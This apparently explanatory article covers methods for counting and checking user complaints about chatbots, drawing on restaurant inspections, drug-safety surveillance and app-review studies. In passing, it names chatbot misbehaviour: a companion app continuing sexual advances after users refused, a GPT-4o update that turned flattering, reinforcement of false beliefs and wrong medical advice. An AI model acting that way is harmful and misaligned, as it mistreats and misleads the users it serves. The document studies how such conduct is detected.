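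Inspectors also check many things that diners can't see. Farronato and Zervas studied 20 common violations separately and found that reviews were more informative about pests and food temperature than about workers' hygiene or building upkeep. For example, the word "roach" became more common in negative reviews before inspectors reported cockroaches. Even so, the predictions were modest, scoring between 0.51 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, depending on the violation and whether the software used reviews.

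The inspections are also an imperfect standard. Farronato and Zervas found that suspiciously many restaurants scored exactly 13 points, the most allowed for an A, which suggests that some inspectors are lenient near the limit. If a diner's complaint conflicts with a score of 13, the inspector may be wrong.

*Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors?* (INFORMS, 2026) reports that the two researchers still see some use for reviews in choosing which restaurants to inspect. The evidence so far suggests that reviews are more promising for finding cockroaches than for predicting overall inspection scores. *Investigating the Association Between Text-Based Indications of Foodborne Illness from Yelp Reviews* (Shaveet, Su and colleagues, 2025) found almost no correlation between signs of illness in New York reviews and inspection scores in 2023. But the study compared neighbourhood averages, which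 can hide one bad kitchen among many clean ones.

Diners who are right that they have food poisoning can still blame the wrong restaurant. *Machine-learned epidemiology* used anonymous search and location data to find restaurants whose visitors later searched for symptoms of food poisoning. In 38 percent of cases, the restaurant that had probably caused the illness was not the last one the person had visited. In those cases, a complaint about the most recent restaurant would send inspectors to the wrong place. Laurenzo apparently made a similar mistake in blaming a visible update to Claude Code for the effects of other changes.

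### Drug side effects on Twitter and Facebook

Regulators and drug companies have hoped that social media would reveal side effects before official reports did. WEB-RADR, a European project, tested this on 75 drugs. For *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection* (2018), Caster, Dietrich and colleagues collected Twitter and Facebook posts from March 2012 to March 2015 and used software to find mentions of drugs and symptoms. They then applied standard statistical methods, some of which detect symptoms mentioned unusually often with a particular drug.

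The researchers measured success against two lists of side effects that experts had already confirmed, one of 200 safety signals and one of 62 changes to US drug labels. They ran the same methods on VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects.

| | Twitter and Facebook | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| Posts, first list | 4.3 million | |
| Posts, second list | 2.0 million | |
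| Ranking score, first list | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.64 to 0.69 |
| Ranking score, second list | 0.48 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.67 |
| Early detections, first list | at best 31 of 200 | 66 of 200 |
| Early detections, second list | at best 4 of 62 | 17 of 62 |

The ranking score is the chance that a method ranks a real side effect above a symptom the drug is not known to cause, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With a score near 0.5, an analyst who lowers the alarm threshold enough to catch 30 percent of the real side effects should expect false alarms for about 30 percent of the other symptoms. The 31 early detections are therefore less impressive than they sound, because random alarms would also be right some of the time.

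Caster and colleagues concluded that this kind of broad search performs poorly and shouldn't replace other safety work. Critics have blamed the software more than the posts. *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 60 studies, calls the project's text recognition extremely basic even for its time, because it mainly matched strings of characters. Such software could easily miss a patient who wrote that their legs were "killing" them. A modern language model would probably recognise more of these descriptions, so the result is not a fair test of what analysts could now do with social media.

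But better software can't recover information that people never posted. In *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?*, Duh, Cremieux and colleagues (2016) compared 998 posts about the cholesterol drug atorvastatin on a patient-review site with 69,003 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration. For muscle pain, 2.5 percent of the events in the reviews were serious, against 38.2 percent in the official reports. An analyst who relied on the reviews would have thought the problem was much milder.

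VigiBase reports are also mostly voluntary, so voluntary reporting alone can't explain why the social media posts did worse. People who report to VigiBase name a suspected drug and a reaction, while someone who posts "no sleep again, thanks Prozac" may be joking.

### Which chatbot complaints can investigators confirm?

Complaints held up best when they described a specific event that was hard to mistake for something else, such as vomiting after a meal or Thai characters in the middle of an English answer. They also held up better when the effect soon followed the cause and an investigator could easily check the report, by telephoning the diner or looking up the conversation. Drug side effects are often harder to recognise, may begin weeks after the first dose and can require medical records to confirm.

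No study has varied these features one at a time, and restaurants differ from medicines in many other ways. Farronato and Zervas come closest to isolating the effect of visibility, because they used the same reviews and inspections to compare violations that diners can see with those they can't.

Chatbot behaviour varies widely by the same standards:

| Behaviour | Would the user recognise it? | Delay | Possible check |
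|---|---|---|---|
| Flirting after a clear refusal | Usually | None | Read the conversation |
| Wrong medical advice | Often not | Hours to years | Ask a doctor to read the conversation, then check medical records |
| Support for a false belief | Rarely, while the belief lasts | Days to months | Read the conversation and establish the facts |
| Emotional dependence | Slowly, if at all | Months | Interview the user repeatedly |

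Complaints about unwanted flirting are the most similar to complaints about food poisoning, although nobody compared the Replika reviews with the conversations behind them. Outside researchers can't inspect a company's records the way a health inspector can inspect a restaurant's kitchen, so they depend on users to share their conversations. A company can check complaints more easily if it has the user's permission. Cherny needed only five transcripts to rule out one explanation for the faults in Claude Code.

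If an investigator has no transcript and repeats the user's prompts, failing to reproduce the fault is only weak evidence that the user was wrong, because a rare fault may not appear. If a fault affects 0.8 percent of requests at random, an investigator who sends 100 has a 45 percent chance of never seeing it, and needs to send 373 to reduce that chance to 5 percent. The fault may also depend on something the user didn't mention, as the Claude Code bug depended on leaving a session idle for an hour.

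Flattery can also be easy to confirm if it appears suddenly, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-4o update, because the company can compare the new version with the previous one. If it grew gradually, users would have no clear point of comparison.

For wrong advice and false beliefs, reading the conversation can show what the chatbot said but not what happened next. Someone might have ignored the advice, or asked the chatbot only after deciding.

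Dependence is the hardest to check, because it can develop over months in which the user's life and the chatbot both change. A user may talk to the chatbot more because they are lonely, or become lonelier because they talk to it more, and may not know which came first. Diners often have trouble identifying the right restaurant after a few days, and someone looking back over a year of conversations has far more possible causes to sort through.

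## How are relevant reviews found and counted without bias?

An investigator with a transcript can check one complaint, but counting how many reviews describe the same behaviour usually requires software, because nobody can read several million reviews. The software will flag some irrelevant reviews and miss some relevant ones. Researchers find the irrelevant ones by reading what the software flagged. To find the relevant ones it missed, they have to read a sample of the remaining reviews, which is slow because few of them are relevant.

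### Defining the behaviour

In *AI-induced sexual harassment*, the study of Replika reviews, the researchers defined harassment before they labelled anything. Their definition covered any unwelcome sexual behaviour that "makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated", and they gave it to GPT-3.5 with unsolicited flirting as an example. Such a definition still leaves doubtful cases, so it needs borderline examples with a decision for each. The example reviews below are invented.

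| Review | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Wants $70 before it will sext" | Exclude | The reviewer objects to the price |
| "It asked my daughter for a photo" | Include, marked as second-hand | It describes a specific incident |
| "Saw on the news that it harasses people. Deleted" | Exclude | The reviewer reports no experience of it |
| "Calls me babe, kind of funny" | Exclude | Nothing suggests that it was unwelcome |

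Another team might reasonably include the last review. If both teams publish their rules, readers can see why the counts differ.

Overlapping categories cause similar trouble. *My AI is Lying to Me* (Massenon, Gambo and colleagues, 2025) sorts reviews that report hallucinations into seven types. In one review, an AI that was asked for a poem repeated "cat" ten times. The paper labels this as nonsensical output, although it has a separate type for repetitive output. It labels a picture of a dog with five legs as fabricated information, although it has a separate type for malformed images. The total for each type therefore depends on how the labellers settled such cases.

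People sometimes can't agree on what a label means. In *Security and Privacy Taxonomy Generation from Mobile App Reviews* (2026), two people and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether the categories in a classification of app complaints were novel. One person called 27 percent of them novel, the other 11 percent, and GPT-4o 44 percent. The two people gave the same answer 74 percent of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.19. The researchers can't tell whether GPT-4o was wrong without a settled human answer to compare it with, and they would first need a clearer definition of "novel" to get one.

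### Choosing which reviews to collect

The next step is to decide which stores, countries, languages and dates to include. The counts in the Replika study come from English reviews on the US version of Google Play, so they don't cover complaints written in Italian or posted on the App Store.

Review dates need care when an app has changed. AlMulla, Assi and Hassan (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps*, kept only reviews written after each app began generating text, images, audio or video. This cut their Google Play collection from 4.18 million reviews to 2.44 million. They could not find a start date for 64 of the 193 apps, so they used October 2024, when they confirmed the feature themselves. They probably dropped some earlier reviews of these apps that concerned generative AI.

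A filtering rule can also affect two stores differently. AlMulla and colleagues removed reviews of three words or fewer, which cut 37 percent of the remaining Google Play reviews but only 12 percent of those from the App Store. If short reviews rarely describe misbehaviour, removing them raises the share of complaints more on Google Play, even if both stores had the same share before.

Some researchers also limit the number of reviews per app. The latest 1,000 reviews might cover a day for a popular app and several years for an obscure one, so a comparison between them would also compare different periods. *The AI Invisibility Effect* (Kraishan, 2026) describes a limit of 1,000 reviews per app but reports 1.48 million reviews of 422 apps, an average of 3,518 per app. The limit and the average can't both be true of the same collection, and readers can't tell which reviews the limit excluded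 without knowing how it worked.

Duplicates are likely when researchers collect reviews every day or combine several tools, as Kraishan did for the App Store. It is safest to remove them using the store's review identifier. Matching by text would delete genuine reviews, since many different people write "creepy app". If a reviewer has edited a review, researchers should keep the dated versions but count the person once. Kraishan replaced reviewers' names with codes, which protects their identities but still shows when two reviews come from the same account.

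Researchers counting a behaviour should collect reviews at every star level. AlMulla and colleagues found that reviews about emotional connection with the AI averaged 4.8 stars, among the highest ratings of any topic in their data. Over time, these reviews shifted from the novelty of the conversations towards dependence and addiction. A study of dependence that kept only one-star reviews would probably miss much of the evidence. Filtering for negative wording would have the same problem, because someone who says they can't stop talking to a chatbot may mean it as a compliment. Researchers can still report one-star reviews separately at the end.

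The Replika researchers excluded reviews longer than 68 tokens to save money, because OpenAI charged them for the text GPT-3.5 processed. They could have limited the cost by labelling a random tenth of the long reviews and multiplying the resulting count by ten. This would be less precise than labelling every long review, but it wouldn't systematically exclude the people who explained what happened in most detail.

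### Four ways to find candidates

*Keyword search* takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but it finds only the words on its list. Kraishan searched for 74 terms such as "machine learning", "GPT" and "smart reply", and found them in 11.9 percent of reviews, although 47.4 percent of the apps had AI features. He concludes that people often don't recognise AI when they use it. That may be true, but "it keeps flirting with me" is a complaint about AI that contains none of these examples. The two percentages also aren't directly comparable, because even people who know that an app uses AI often review its price or its crashes.

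Moral complaints are especially hard to search for because people use a more varied vocabulary for ethical concerns, as Sorathiya and Ginde (2024) note in *Beyond Keywords*. To find privacy complaints in 43,647 reviews of mental-health apps, they tried software that judges whether a review implies a given statement, such as that the app shares personal data, and then used a language model to classify the results. AlMulla and colleagues write that this approach finds feedback that keyword methods often miss.

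Keyword searches also return irrelevant reviews. Massenon and colleagues required each review to contain a word connected with AI, such as "bot" or "answer", and a phrase that suggests a hallucination, such as "makes no sense". The invented review "Support won't answer and the new price makes no sense" meets both conditions, but it is about customer support and pricing.

*Topic clustering* groups reviews with similar content, and researchers or a language model then name the groups. It can reveal complaints that nobody thought to look for, but it tends to miss rare ones. AlMulla and colleagues had a language model read about 2,300 reviews from each category of app and list the ten main topics. A behaviour mentioned in 0.5 percent of reviews would appear about 12 times in that sample, probably too few to make the top ten. The model then gave each review a single topic, so a review that complained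 about both harassment and the price would count towards only one of them.

Clustering also works badly on small collections. In categories with fewer than 1,000 usable reviews, AlMulla and colleagues got overlapping topics such as "User Experience" and "User Interface", and they excluded eight such categories. One was Health & Fitness, where Luka had listed Replika.

The companion-app study used *similarity search*, which can match "won't take no for an answer" with "kept going after I refused". But the results depend on which example review the researchers start from and how many matches they retrieve.

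An *LLM judge* reads each review and applies the definition, so it can recognise unusual wording. Chhetri and colleagues found that performance depends heavily on the model. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. When asked only whether a review was about AI, a small version of Meta's Llama model scored 0.25 and a large one scored 0.90. The large one reached 0.94 when the prompt also included one worked example, a list of the app's AI features and an instruction to reason step by step. Adding a second or third example lowered its score.

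The list of features was meant to stop the models from inferring an app's AI features from its name, which their written reasoning showed they often did. A judge might likewise treat any complaint about a companion app called something like "AI Girlfriend" as a complaint about sex.

LLM judges can also miss many cases when the categories are narrow. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) tested three models on evaluative language, meaning language that expresses an opinion. The Mistral model had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.70 when it only had to say whether a passage was evaluative. When it had to sort passages into finer categories, its precision rose to 0.85 but its recall fell to 0.22. A researcher who divides "sexual misconduct" into seven subtypes should check for the same problem, although the passages in this study weren't app reviews.

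Reviews can also be lost when a model fails to label them. AlMulla and colleagues gave their model 100 reviews at a time because it sometimes labelled only some of the reviews in larger batches. They resubmitted any that had no label. A researcher who doesn't compare the number of labels with the number of reviews could lose data without noticing.

### The study of reported hallucinations

Massenon and colleagues combined several of these methods. They started with about 3 million reviews of 90 AI apps, written between January 2022 and December 2024.

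| Step | Reviews left |
|---|---|
| Collect reviews | about 3,000,000 |
| Keep those with a word connected with AI | about 350,000 |
| Keep those with a word or phrase that suggests a hallucination | about 20,000 |
| Select reviews for people to read | 1,000 |
| Keep those that clearly report a hallucination | 350 |

To select the 1,000, an algorithm scored each of the 20,000 reviews. Reviews scored higher if they used AI words and hallucination words in the same sentence, fitted a relevant topic or sounded strongly negative. Reviews that met the word or topic test got extra points if they had a low rating, such as one or two stars.

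This design suits the study's main purpose of collecting and describing varied examples. Of the 350 confirmed reports, 38 percent concerned factual errors, 25 percent nonsensical or irrelevant answers and 15 percent invented information. But these shares partly reflect which phrases the researchers searched for. The finding that reviewers often write "made up" is partly circular for the same reason. The low average rating of 1.8 stars is also partly circular, because the algorithm favoured low-rated reviews.

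The study also estimates that about 1.75 percent of the 20,000 reviews reported hallucinations. This counts the 350 found among the 1,000 reviews that people read and assumes that none of the other 19,000 was relevant. If the 1,000 were the highest-scoring reviews, 1.75 percent is a minimum. But the study also describes them as a random sample drawn in proportion from each category of app. In that case the best estimate would be 35 percent, or 7,000 reviews instead of 350.

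The accuracy figures are also puzzling. Massenon and colleagues report a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.78 for the algorithm, but the annotators confirmed only 350 of the 1,000 reviews it selected, a precision of 0.35. Both published figures would fit if the algorithm had flagged 420 of those 1,000 in a second selection and been right about 273, but the study doesn't mention one. In any case, the recall covers only the 1,000 reviews that people read, so it doesn't account for reports that the algorithm ranked too low or that the two keyword filters had already removed.

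Massenon and colleagues acknowledge that their filters may miss unconventional wording and that 1.75 percent isn't the prevalence among all app reviews. The study is good evidence that users report several kinds of hallucination, but it doesn't reliably measure how many reviews do so.

### What agreement between labellers can hide

Before trusting a model's labels, researchers compare them with labels from people, who should work independently and, ideally, without seeing the model's answer. AlMulla and colleagues instead had two people judge whether each topic the model had chosen was correct, which could make them more inclined to accept a plausible answer. Agreement between the two was moderate, with a kappa of 0.56. They disagreed mostly about vague reviews, for which one person accepted the model's topic more readily than the other.

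The researchers report 91 percent accuracy, but only for their best setup, which was checked on roughly 480 reviews. The 4,353 manual checks they mention covered 45 combinations of app category, filtering and instructions, and the best setup accounts for five of those. In this setup, the model chose the wrong topic for 2 percent of reviews, missed a topic in 3 percent and gave a topic to 4 percent that should have had none.

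Accuracy is a bad measure for rare complaints. If 2.3 percent of reviews are relevant, a program that never flags anything is 97.7 percent accurate. Accuracy can also overstate a model's performance on common subjects. In *User Reviews as a Source for Usability Requirements* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly labelled 79.6 percent of 300 reviews as relevant or irrelevant to usability, but for one of the three apps its kappa with the human labels, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34.

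Leaving out reviews on which annotators disagree, as Chhetri and colleagues did, also makes a model look better. *Security and Privacy Taxonomy Generation from Mobile App Reviews* gives an idea of how large this effect can be. GPT-4o agreed with one person 74 percent of the time and with the other 72 percent on a question about how detailed the categories were, but it matched them 84.8 percent of the time on items where the two people agreed with each other.

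In the Replika study, two annotators labelled 500 reviews as relevant or irrelevant and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.994. But the 800 confirmed reviews make up only 2.3 percent of the 35,105 negative reviews, so a random sample of 500 would contain about 11 relevant ones. The rest would mostly be easy cases about crashes or prices.

Suppose two annotators each mark 11 of the 500 reviews as relevant, but only six of their choices overlap. They agree on 490 reviews, or 98 percent, but disagree about ten of the 16 that either of them marked. Their kappa would be 0.54. Estimates of recall are just as unreliable. A model that finds ten of 11 relevant reviews has a measured recall of 91 percent, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 59 to almost 100 percent.

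Namvarpour and colleagues call the 500 reviews "a subset" and don't explain how they chose them. The kappa of 0.994 suggests that they didn't draw a plain random sample of the negative reviews. Such a sample would contain about 11 relevant reviews, so one disagreement would lower kappa to about 0.95, and no disagreement would make it exactly 1. One disagreement would give 0.994 only if about a fifth of the 500 were relevant (or about four-fifths, which is much less likely).

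Adding relevant reviews to a test set is sensible because it gives labellers more cases on which they might disagree. But a classifier's precision will be higher on that set than on the full collection. Suppose a classifier finds 80 percent of relevant reviews and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. In a test set of 500 reviews, 100 of them relevant, it flags 80 correctly and eight wrongly, a precision of 91 percent. In a collection of 35,105 reviews, 800 of them relevant, it flags 640 correctly and about 686 wrongly, a precision of 48 percent.

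Namvarpour and colleagues avoided this problem by reading all 1,040 reviews that GPT-3.5 flagged. They had also measured its agreement with the human annotators on the 500 reviews, using Fleiss' kappa, which can cover more than two labellers. The score was 0.80 for GPT-3.5 and 0.84 for the more expensive GPT-4. If these scores include both annotators, the annotators' near-perfect agreement with each other raises the scores, and GPT-3.5's own agreement with them would be closer to 0.70.

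*Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) is a better example of how to report agreement on rare labels. It gives several measures of agreement for each label and the number of cases behind them, so readers can see when a high score rests on very few cases.

### Reading what the software left out

GPT-3.5's precision in the Replika study was 77 percent (800 of 1,040). Its recall on the full set is unknown because the study reports no check of the 34,065 reviews that GPT-3.5 didn't flag. A researcher could estimate recall by reading a random sample of 500 of those reviews. The results below are hypothetical.

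| Relevant reviews in the audit | Estimated number missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 500 | 0, but possibly up to about 204 | at least about 80% |
| 5 of 500 | about 341 | about 70% |

If a random sample of *n* reviews contains no relevant ones, the share in the whole collection could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. This is called the *rule of three*. For a sample of 500, the limit is 0.6 percent, or about 204 of 34,065 reviews. The rule works because, if the true share were 0.6 percent, a sample of 500 would contain no relevant reviews only about 5 percent of the time.

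Five relevant reviews would be 1 percent of the sample, which implies about 341 missed reviews in the whole collection. The recall would then be 800 out of 1,141, or 70 percent. Because five is a small number, the same result would be compatible with roughly 110 to 790 missed reviews, or a recall between about 50 and 88 percent. Reading 2,000 reviews would narrow this range considerably. If none of them was relevant, the upper limit on missed reviews would fall from 204 to about 51.

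Searching unflagged reviews for words such as "creepy" is an efficient way to find missed cases and improve the instructions to the model, but the share of missed cases among those reviews can't be applied to all 34,065. To estimate the total as well, the researcher can sample unflagged reviews with and without such words separately, multiply the share of missed cases in each sample by the size of its group, and add the results.

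This audit would cover only the last filter. The length limits and the sentiment filter had already removed 119,210 of the 154,315 reviews, and some of those may also have described harassment. Even if a random sample of 500 removed reviews contained no relevant ones, there could still be up to about 715 among all those removed, by the rule of three. The researcher should therefore audit each filter separately or say that the recall applies only to negative reviews of moderate length.

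### Correcting the count

Once researchers know how often a classifier makes each kind of mistake, they can correct its count. Besides recall, they need its *specificity*, the share of irrelevant reviews that it correctly leaves unflagged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies a standard method, the Rogan–Gladen correction of 1978, to LLM judges. It starts from the fact that the flagged reviews are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

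flagged share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives:

**true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)**

In the hypothetical case where the audit finds five relevant reviews, the values are as follows.

- GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of 35,105 reviews, so the flagged share is 2.96 percent.
- It found 800 of about 1,141 relevant reviews, so recall is 70.1 percent.
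- It wrongly flagged 240 of about 33,964 irrelevant reviews, so specificity is 99.29 percent.

The true share is (0.0296 + 0.9929 − 1) / (0.701 + 0.9929 − 1), or about 3.25 percent of the negative reviews. Adding the 341 missed reviews to the 800 confirmed ones gives the same answer, so the formula isn't needed here. It is useful when researchers apply the same classifier to new reviews that nobody has time to check. If the classifier flagged 4 percent of the next batch, the corrected share would be about 4.7 percent.

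When complaints are rare, the estimate depends heavily on specificity. If specificity were 98.29 percent instead of 99.29, the estimate of 3.25 percent would fall to about 1.8 percent. Researchers therefore have to measure specificity on many irrelevant reviews, and on the same kind of reviews they want to count. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of comments on scientific papers, reports a specificity of 96.8 percent for a different model and task. Applied to the Replika reviews, that figure would imply false alarms for 3.2 percent of irrelevant reviews, which is more than the 2.96 percent of all reviews that GPT-3.5 flagged. The formula would then give a negative share, which researchers usually replace with zero, even though people had confirmed 800 relevant reviews.

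Replacing negative estimates with zero can make the results too high overall. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) tested the correction in simulated antibody surveys and found that its estimates were too high when the true share was 5 percent or less and specificity was 95 percent or less. This was mainly because negative estimates were raised to zero, while estimates that were too high were left unchanged.

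*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable when the classifier is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero and small errors in measuring recall or specificity produce large errors in the result. If the classifier flags nothing, the correction can't help at all. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that checked the work of automated customer-service agents and caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. It flagged nothing in one batch, which gave almost no information about how many failures the batch contained.

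The method also assumes that recall and specificity stay the same from one batch to the next. After a news report about a chatbot, reviewers may adopt a new phrase for its behaviour, and a classifier may miss reviews that use it. Researchers who track complaints over time therefore need to repeat the audit, especially after publicity or an update to the LLM judge.

Even if researchers labelled all 154,315 Replika reviews perfectly, they would know only how many reviews complained of harassment, not how many users had experienced it.

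## How is a recurring fault told from scattered complaints?

Eight hundred reviews with the same label might describe one fault that 800 people experienced, or dozens of unrelated incidents. To find out which, an investigator has to compare the reviews with one another, then with complaints about other apps and from other months.

### A test for recurrence

Complaints are good evidence of recurring misbehaviour when they meet all four of these conditions.

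| Condition | How to check it | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Several people report it independently | Count people instead of posts, and merge duplicates from different channels | One person who complains many times |
| They describe the same specific behaviour | Define the behaviour before searching, and note the matching detail in each account | A broad label that covers unrelated complaints |
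| The incidents have more than one date or app version | Use the date of the incident if the reviewer gives one | A single outage or one bad afternoon |
| The details don't come from the news or other reviews | Find where each detail first appeared in public, and look for accounts from before then | Copying and suggestion |

Three independent accounts are a sensible minimum for calling a fault recurring. In drug-safety data, the usual minimum for a statistical pattern is three reports, or sometimes five, according to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024). A complaint backed by fewer than three accounts can still be true, because some faults affect few people or last only a few days before the company removes them.

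A definition of "the same behaviour" can be too broad or too narrow, and drug regulators have the same difficulty with symptoms. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) treats two terms as synonyms if someone reporting a single patient, without a specialist's help, might be unable to choose between them. By that standard, "kept flirting after I said no" and "won't stop coming on to me" belong together, but "sent me a nude picture" is a separate behaviour. The guideline also favours screening at the second-finest level of its symptom dictionary, which has worked well in tests.

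Ten detailed accounts that match can be stronger evidence of a recurring fault than a thousand one-star ratings without text. Even if a thousand people left those ratings independently, they may all be reacting to something other than the chatbot's behaviour, as in the ChatGPT surge of February 2026.

By a rough calculation, details like the blurred pictures in the Replika reviews are very unlikely to match by accident. Suppose 500 reviewers of a companion app are lying or mistaken, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening to describe the same odd sequence. The expected number of matching reviews is 0.5, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in a billion. If ten reviews did match, copying would be the only serious alternative to a real fault.

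Drug-safety researchers have tested whether detail in reports helps. *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that scores each drug-symptom pair in VigiBase. A pair scores higher if it is reported unusually often, or if its reports are complete or recent, include a written account, or come from several countries. A pair with unusually frequent reporting and nothing else scores 0.023. In the paper's invented example, a pair with only eight reports scores 0.19 because several of them are recent and well documented and they come from several countries.

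In practice, the staff reviewed 194 pairs that vigiRank had ranked highly, and 6 (3.1 percent) became official signals. Between 2009 and 2013, when the staff relied only on unusually frequent reporting, 19 of 1,592 pairs (1.2 percent) became signals. None of these pairs had more than 30 reports. The size of the improvement is uncertain because six is a small number and the two periods differed in other ways, including who did the reviewing. Medical reports are also more structured than app reviews. Still, the result supports reading a few good accounts before many poor ones.

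### Choosing a denominator

Even when complaints pass the test for recurrence, their number can't show which of two apps has the bigger problem, because a popular app attracts more complaints of every kind. In September 2026, the South African technology news site IT-Online published a ranking of 20 AI tools by "frustration" on Reddit. Go Humanize AI compiled the ranking by counting mentions of each tool together with "error", "not working", "broken", "annoying", "slow" or "frustrating".

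| Tool | Rank | All six terms | "Not working" | "Broken" | "Annoying" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1 | 42,146,000 | 22,600,000 | 2,800,000 | 688,000 |
| Character.AI | 2 | 22,437,000 | 172,000 | 6,410,000 | 9,280,000 |
| Claude | 3 | 9,771,200 | 8,630,000 | 341,000 | 126,000 |
| QuillBot | 20 | 16,920 | 10,200 | 1,000 | 1,090 |

IT-Online acknowledges that larger platforms "may naturally appear more often" and that the study doesn't measure quality. The ranking therefore can't show that ChatGPT is more frustrating to use than QuillBot, a much smaller writing tool.

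Dividing by the number of users would not make these counts reliable. They can include praise, such as "ChatGPT fixed the error in my code", and they probably count a post twice if it contains both "slow" and "annoying". The mix of terms also differs strangely between chatbots. Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, has 37 times as many mentions of "broken" as of "not working", while Claude has 25 times as many of "not working" as of "broken". Either their users have very different vocabularies or the searches didn't work equally well for both.

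With better counts, the meaning of the result depends on the denominator. The 800 harassment reviews in *AI-induced sexual harassment*, for example, were 2.3 percent of the negative reviews and 0.5 percent of all reviews, but amounted to at most 8 per 100,000 registered users.

| Complaints divided by | What the ratio means | What can change it without a change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | How much of what reviewers write concerns the behaviour | Other complaints, rating prompts, protests |
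| Active users | How often users complain about it | Publicity, and how easy it is to complain |
| Conversations | How many complaints a given amount of use produces | The same, and how the company counts a conversation |

Active users are a better denominator than registered users, because someone who left two years ago can't encounter a new fault. But people may use some apps much more than others. If people hold 50 conversations a month with a companion chatbot and five with a homework helper, and both misbehave in 1 percent of conversations, the companion will misbehave ten times as often per user. Dividing by the number of conversations removes this difference, though outsiders rarely have that number.

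None of these ratios is the prevalence of the behaviour, because all of them count only complaints.

### Disproportionality

Drug regulators often lack a reliable count of the people taking a medicine, so they look for *disproportionality*, meaning that a problem makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. The same method works with reviews, and outsiders know the total number of those. In this hypothetical case, an investigator compares one companion app with a group of others.

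| | Mention harassment | Don't mention it | All reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| App under investigation | 40 (*a*) | 1,960 (*b*) | 2,000 |
| Comparison apps | 60 (*c*) | 29,940 (*d*) | 30,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides one share by the other:

**PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = 2% / 0.2% = 10**

Harassment comes up ten times as often in this app's reviews as in the comparison apps' reviews. The app has 40 mentions in 2,000 reviews, compared with about four expected at the other apps' rate.

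A small number of reviews can produce a high ratio by chance, so analysts calculate a 95 percent confidence interval. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is √(1/*a* − 1/(*a* + *b*) + 1/*c* − 1/(*c* + *d*)), or 0.203 here. Dividing and multiplying the ratio of 10 by *e* to the power of 1.96 × 0.203, which is about 1.49, gives an interval from 6.7 to 14.9. With only four mentions in 200 reviews, the ratio would still be 10, but the interval would run from 3.7 to 27.

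According to Cutroneo and colleagues, one common rule raises an alarm when there are at least three reports and the lower end of the interval is above 1. Another requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. A chi-square that high roughly means that chance alone would produce such a difference less than 5 percent of the time. The hypothetical app easily passes both rules. The European Medicines Agency recommends reducing false alarms by requiring more reports instead of a higher ratio, because a real side effect may raise a patient's risk only slightly.

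The ratio compares shares of reviews, so it does not measure the risk to users. If the app and the comparison group each have a million users, the app has 40 harassment complaints per million users and the comparison group has 60. The ratio is still 10, only because the app's users wrote far fewer reviews about everything else. Cutroneo and colleagues mention that critics use the term "pharmacovigilance syndrome" for the habit of using these ratios to estimate prevalence, prove causes or rank drugs by safety.

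Protest reviews can hide part of a problem here, just as they can in one app's monthly share. Suppose that 1,000 people give the app one star over a business deal. Harassment now appears in 40 of 3,000 reviews, or 1.33 percent, and the ratio falls to 6.7 although the chatbot behaves as before. The new confidence interval, 4.5 to 9.9, excludes the original value of 10 because it accounts for chance but not for a change in who writes reviews.

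*Drug-drug interaction assessment based on a large-scale spontaneous reporting system* calls this *competition bias*. The usual check is to repeat the analysis without the dominant reports. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a 2026 study of two cancer drugs, did this by removing every report that mentioned an infection. An investigator could likewise remove the protest reviews, which would restore the ratio to 10.

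A problem can also look smaller than it is if the comparison group includes apps with the same problem. If the investigator adds another companion app with 100 harassment complaints in 2,000 reviews to the group, the group's share rises from 0.2 to 0.5 percent and the ratio drops from 10 to 4. The cancer researchers checked for this by removing rival treatments strongly linked to the same side effects.

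Comparing similar products can rule out false links, but it can also hide problems the products share. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025) describes an apparent link between a class of diabetes drugs and kidney injury that disappeared when researchers compared the drugs with suitable alternatives. People with diabetes may have kidney trouble whatever they take. Similarly, comparing a companion chatbot with a calculator would show only that people use the two differently. But if every companion app pesters its users, comparing them with one another will make the pestering look normal. It is best to calculate both ratios, one against other companion apps and one against chatbots in general.

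The method has a mixed record outside medical databases. When the WEB-RADR project applied it to Twitter and Facebook posts, the method performed little better than chance. App reviews at least identify the product, but many are as brief and vague as those posts. A high ratio is therefore a reason to read the 40 reviews and apply the test for recurrence, but it isn't enough on its own to support a conclusion about the app.

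### Tracking complaints over time

An investigator can also compare an app's current complaints with its past ones. They count complaints about one behaviour each week and establish a *baseline*, the normal level before the suspected change. A *control chart* then sets a limit that ordinary variation should rarely exceed, often three standard deviations above the average.

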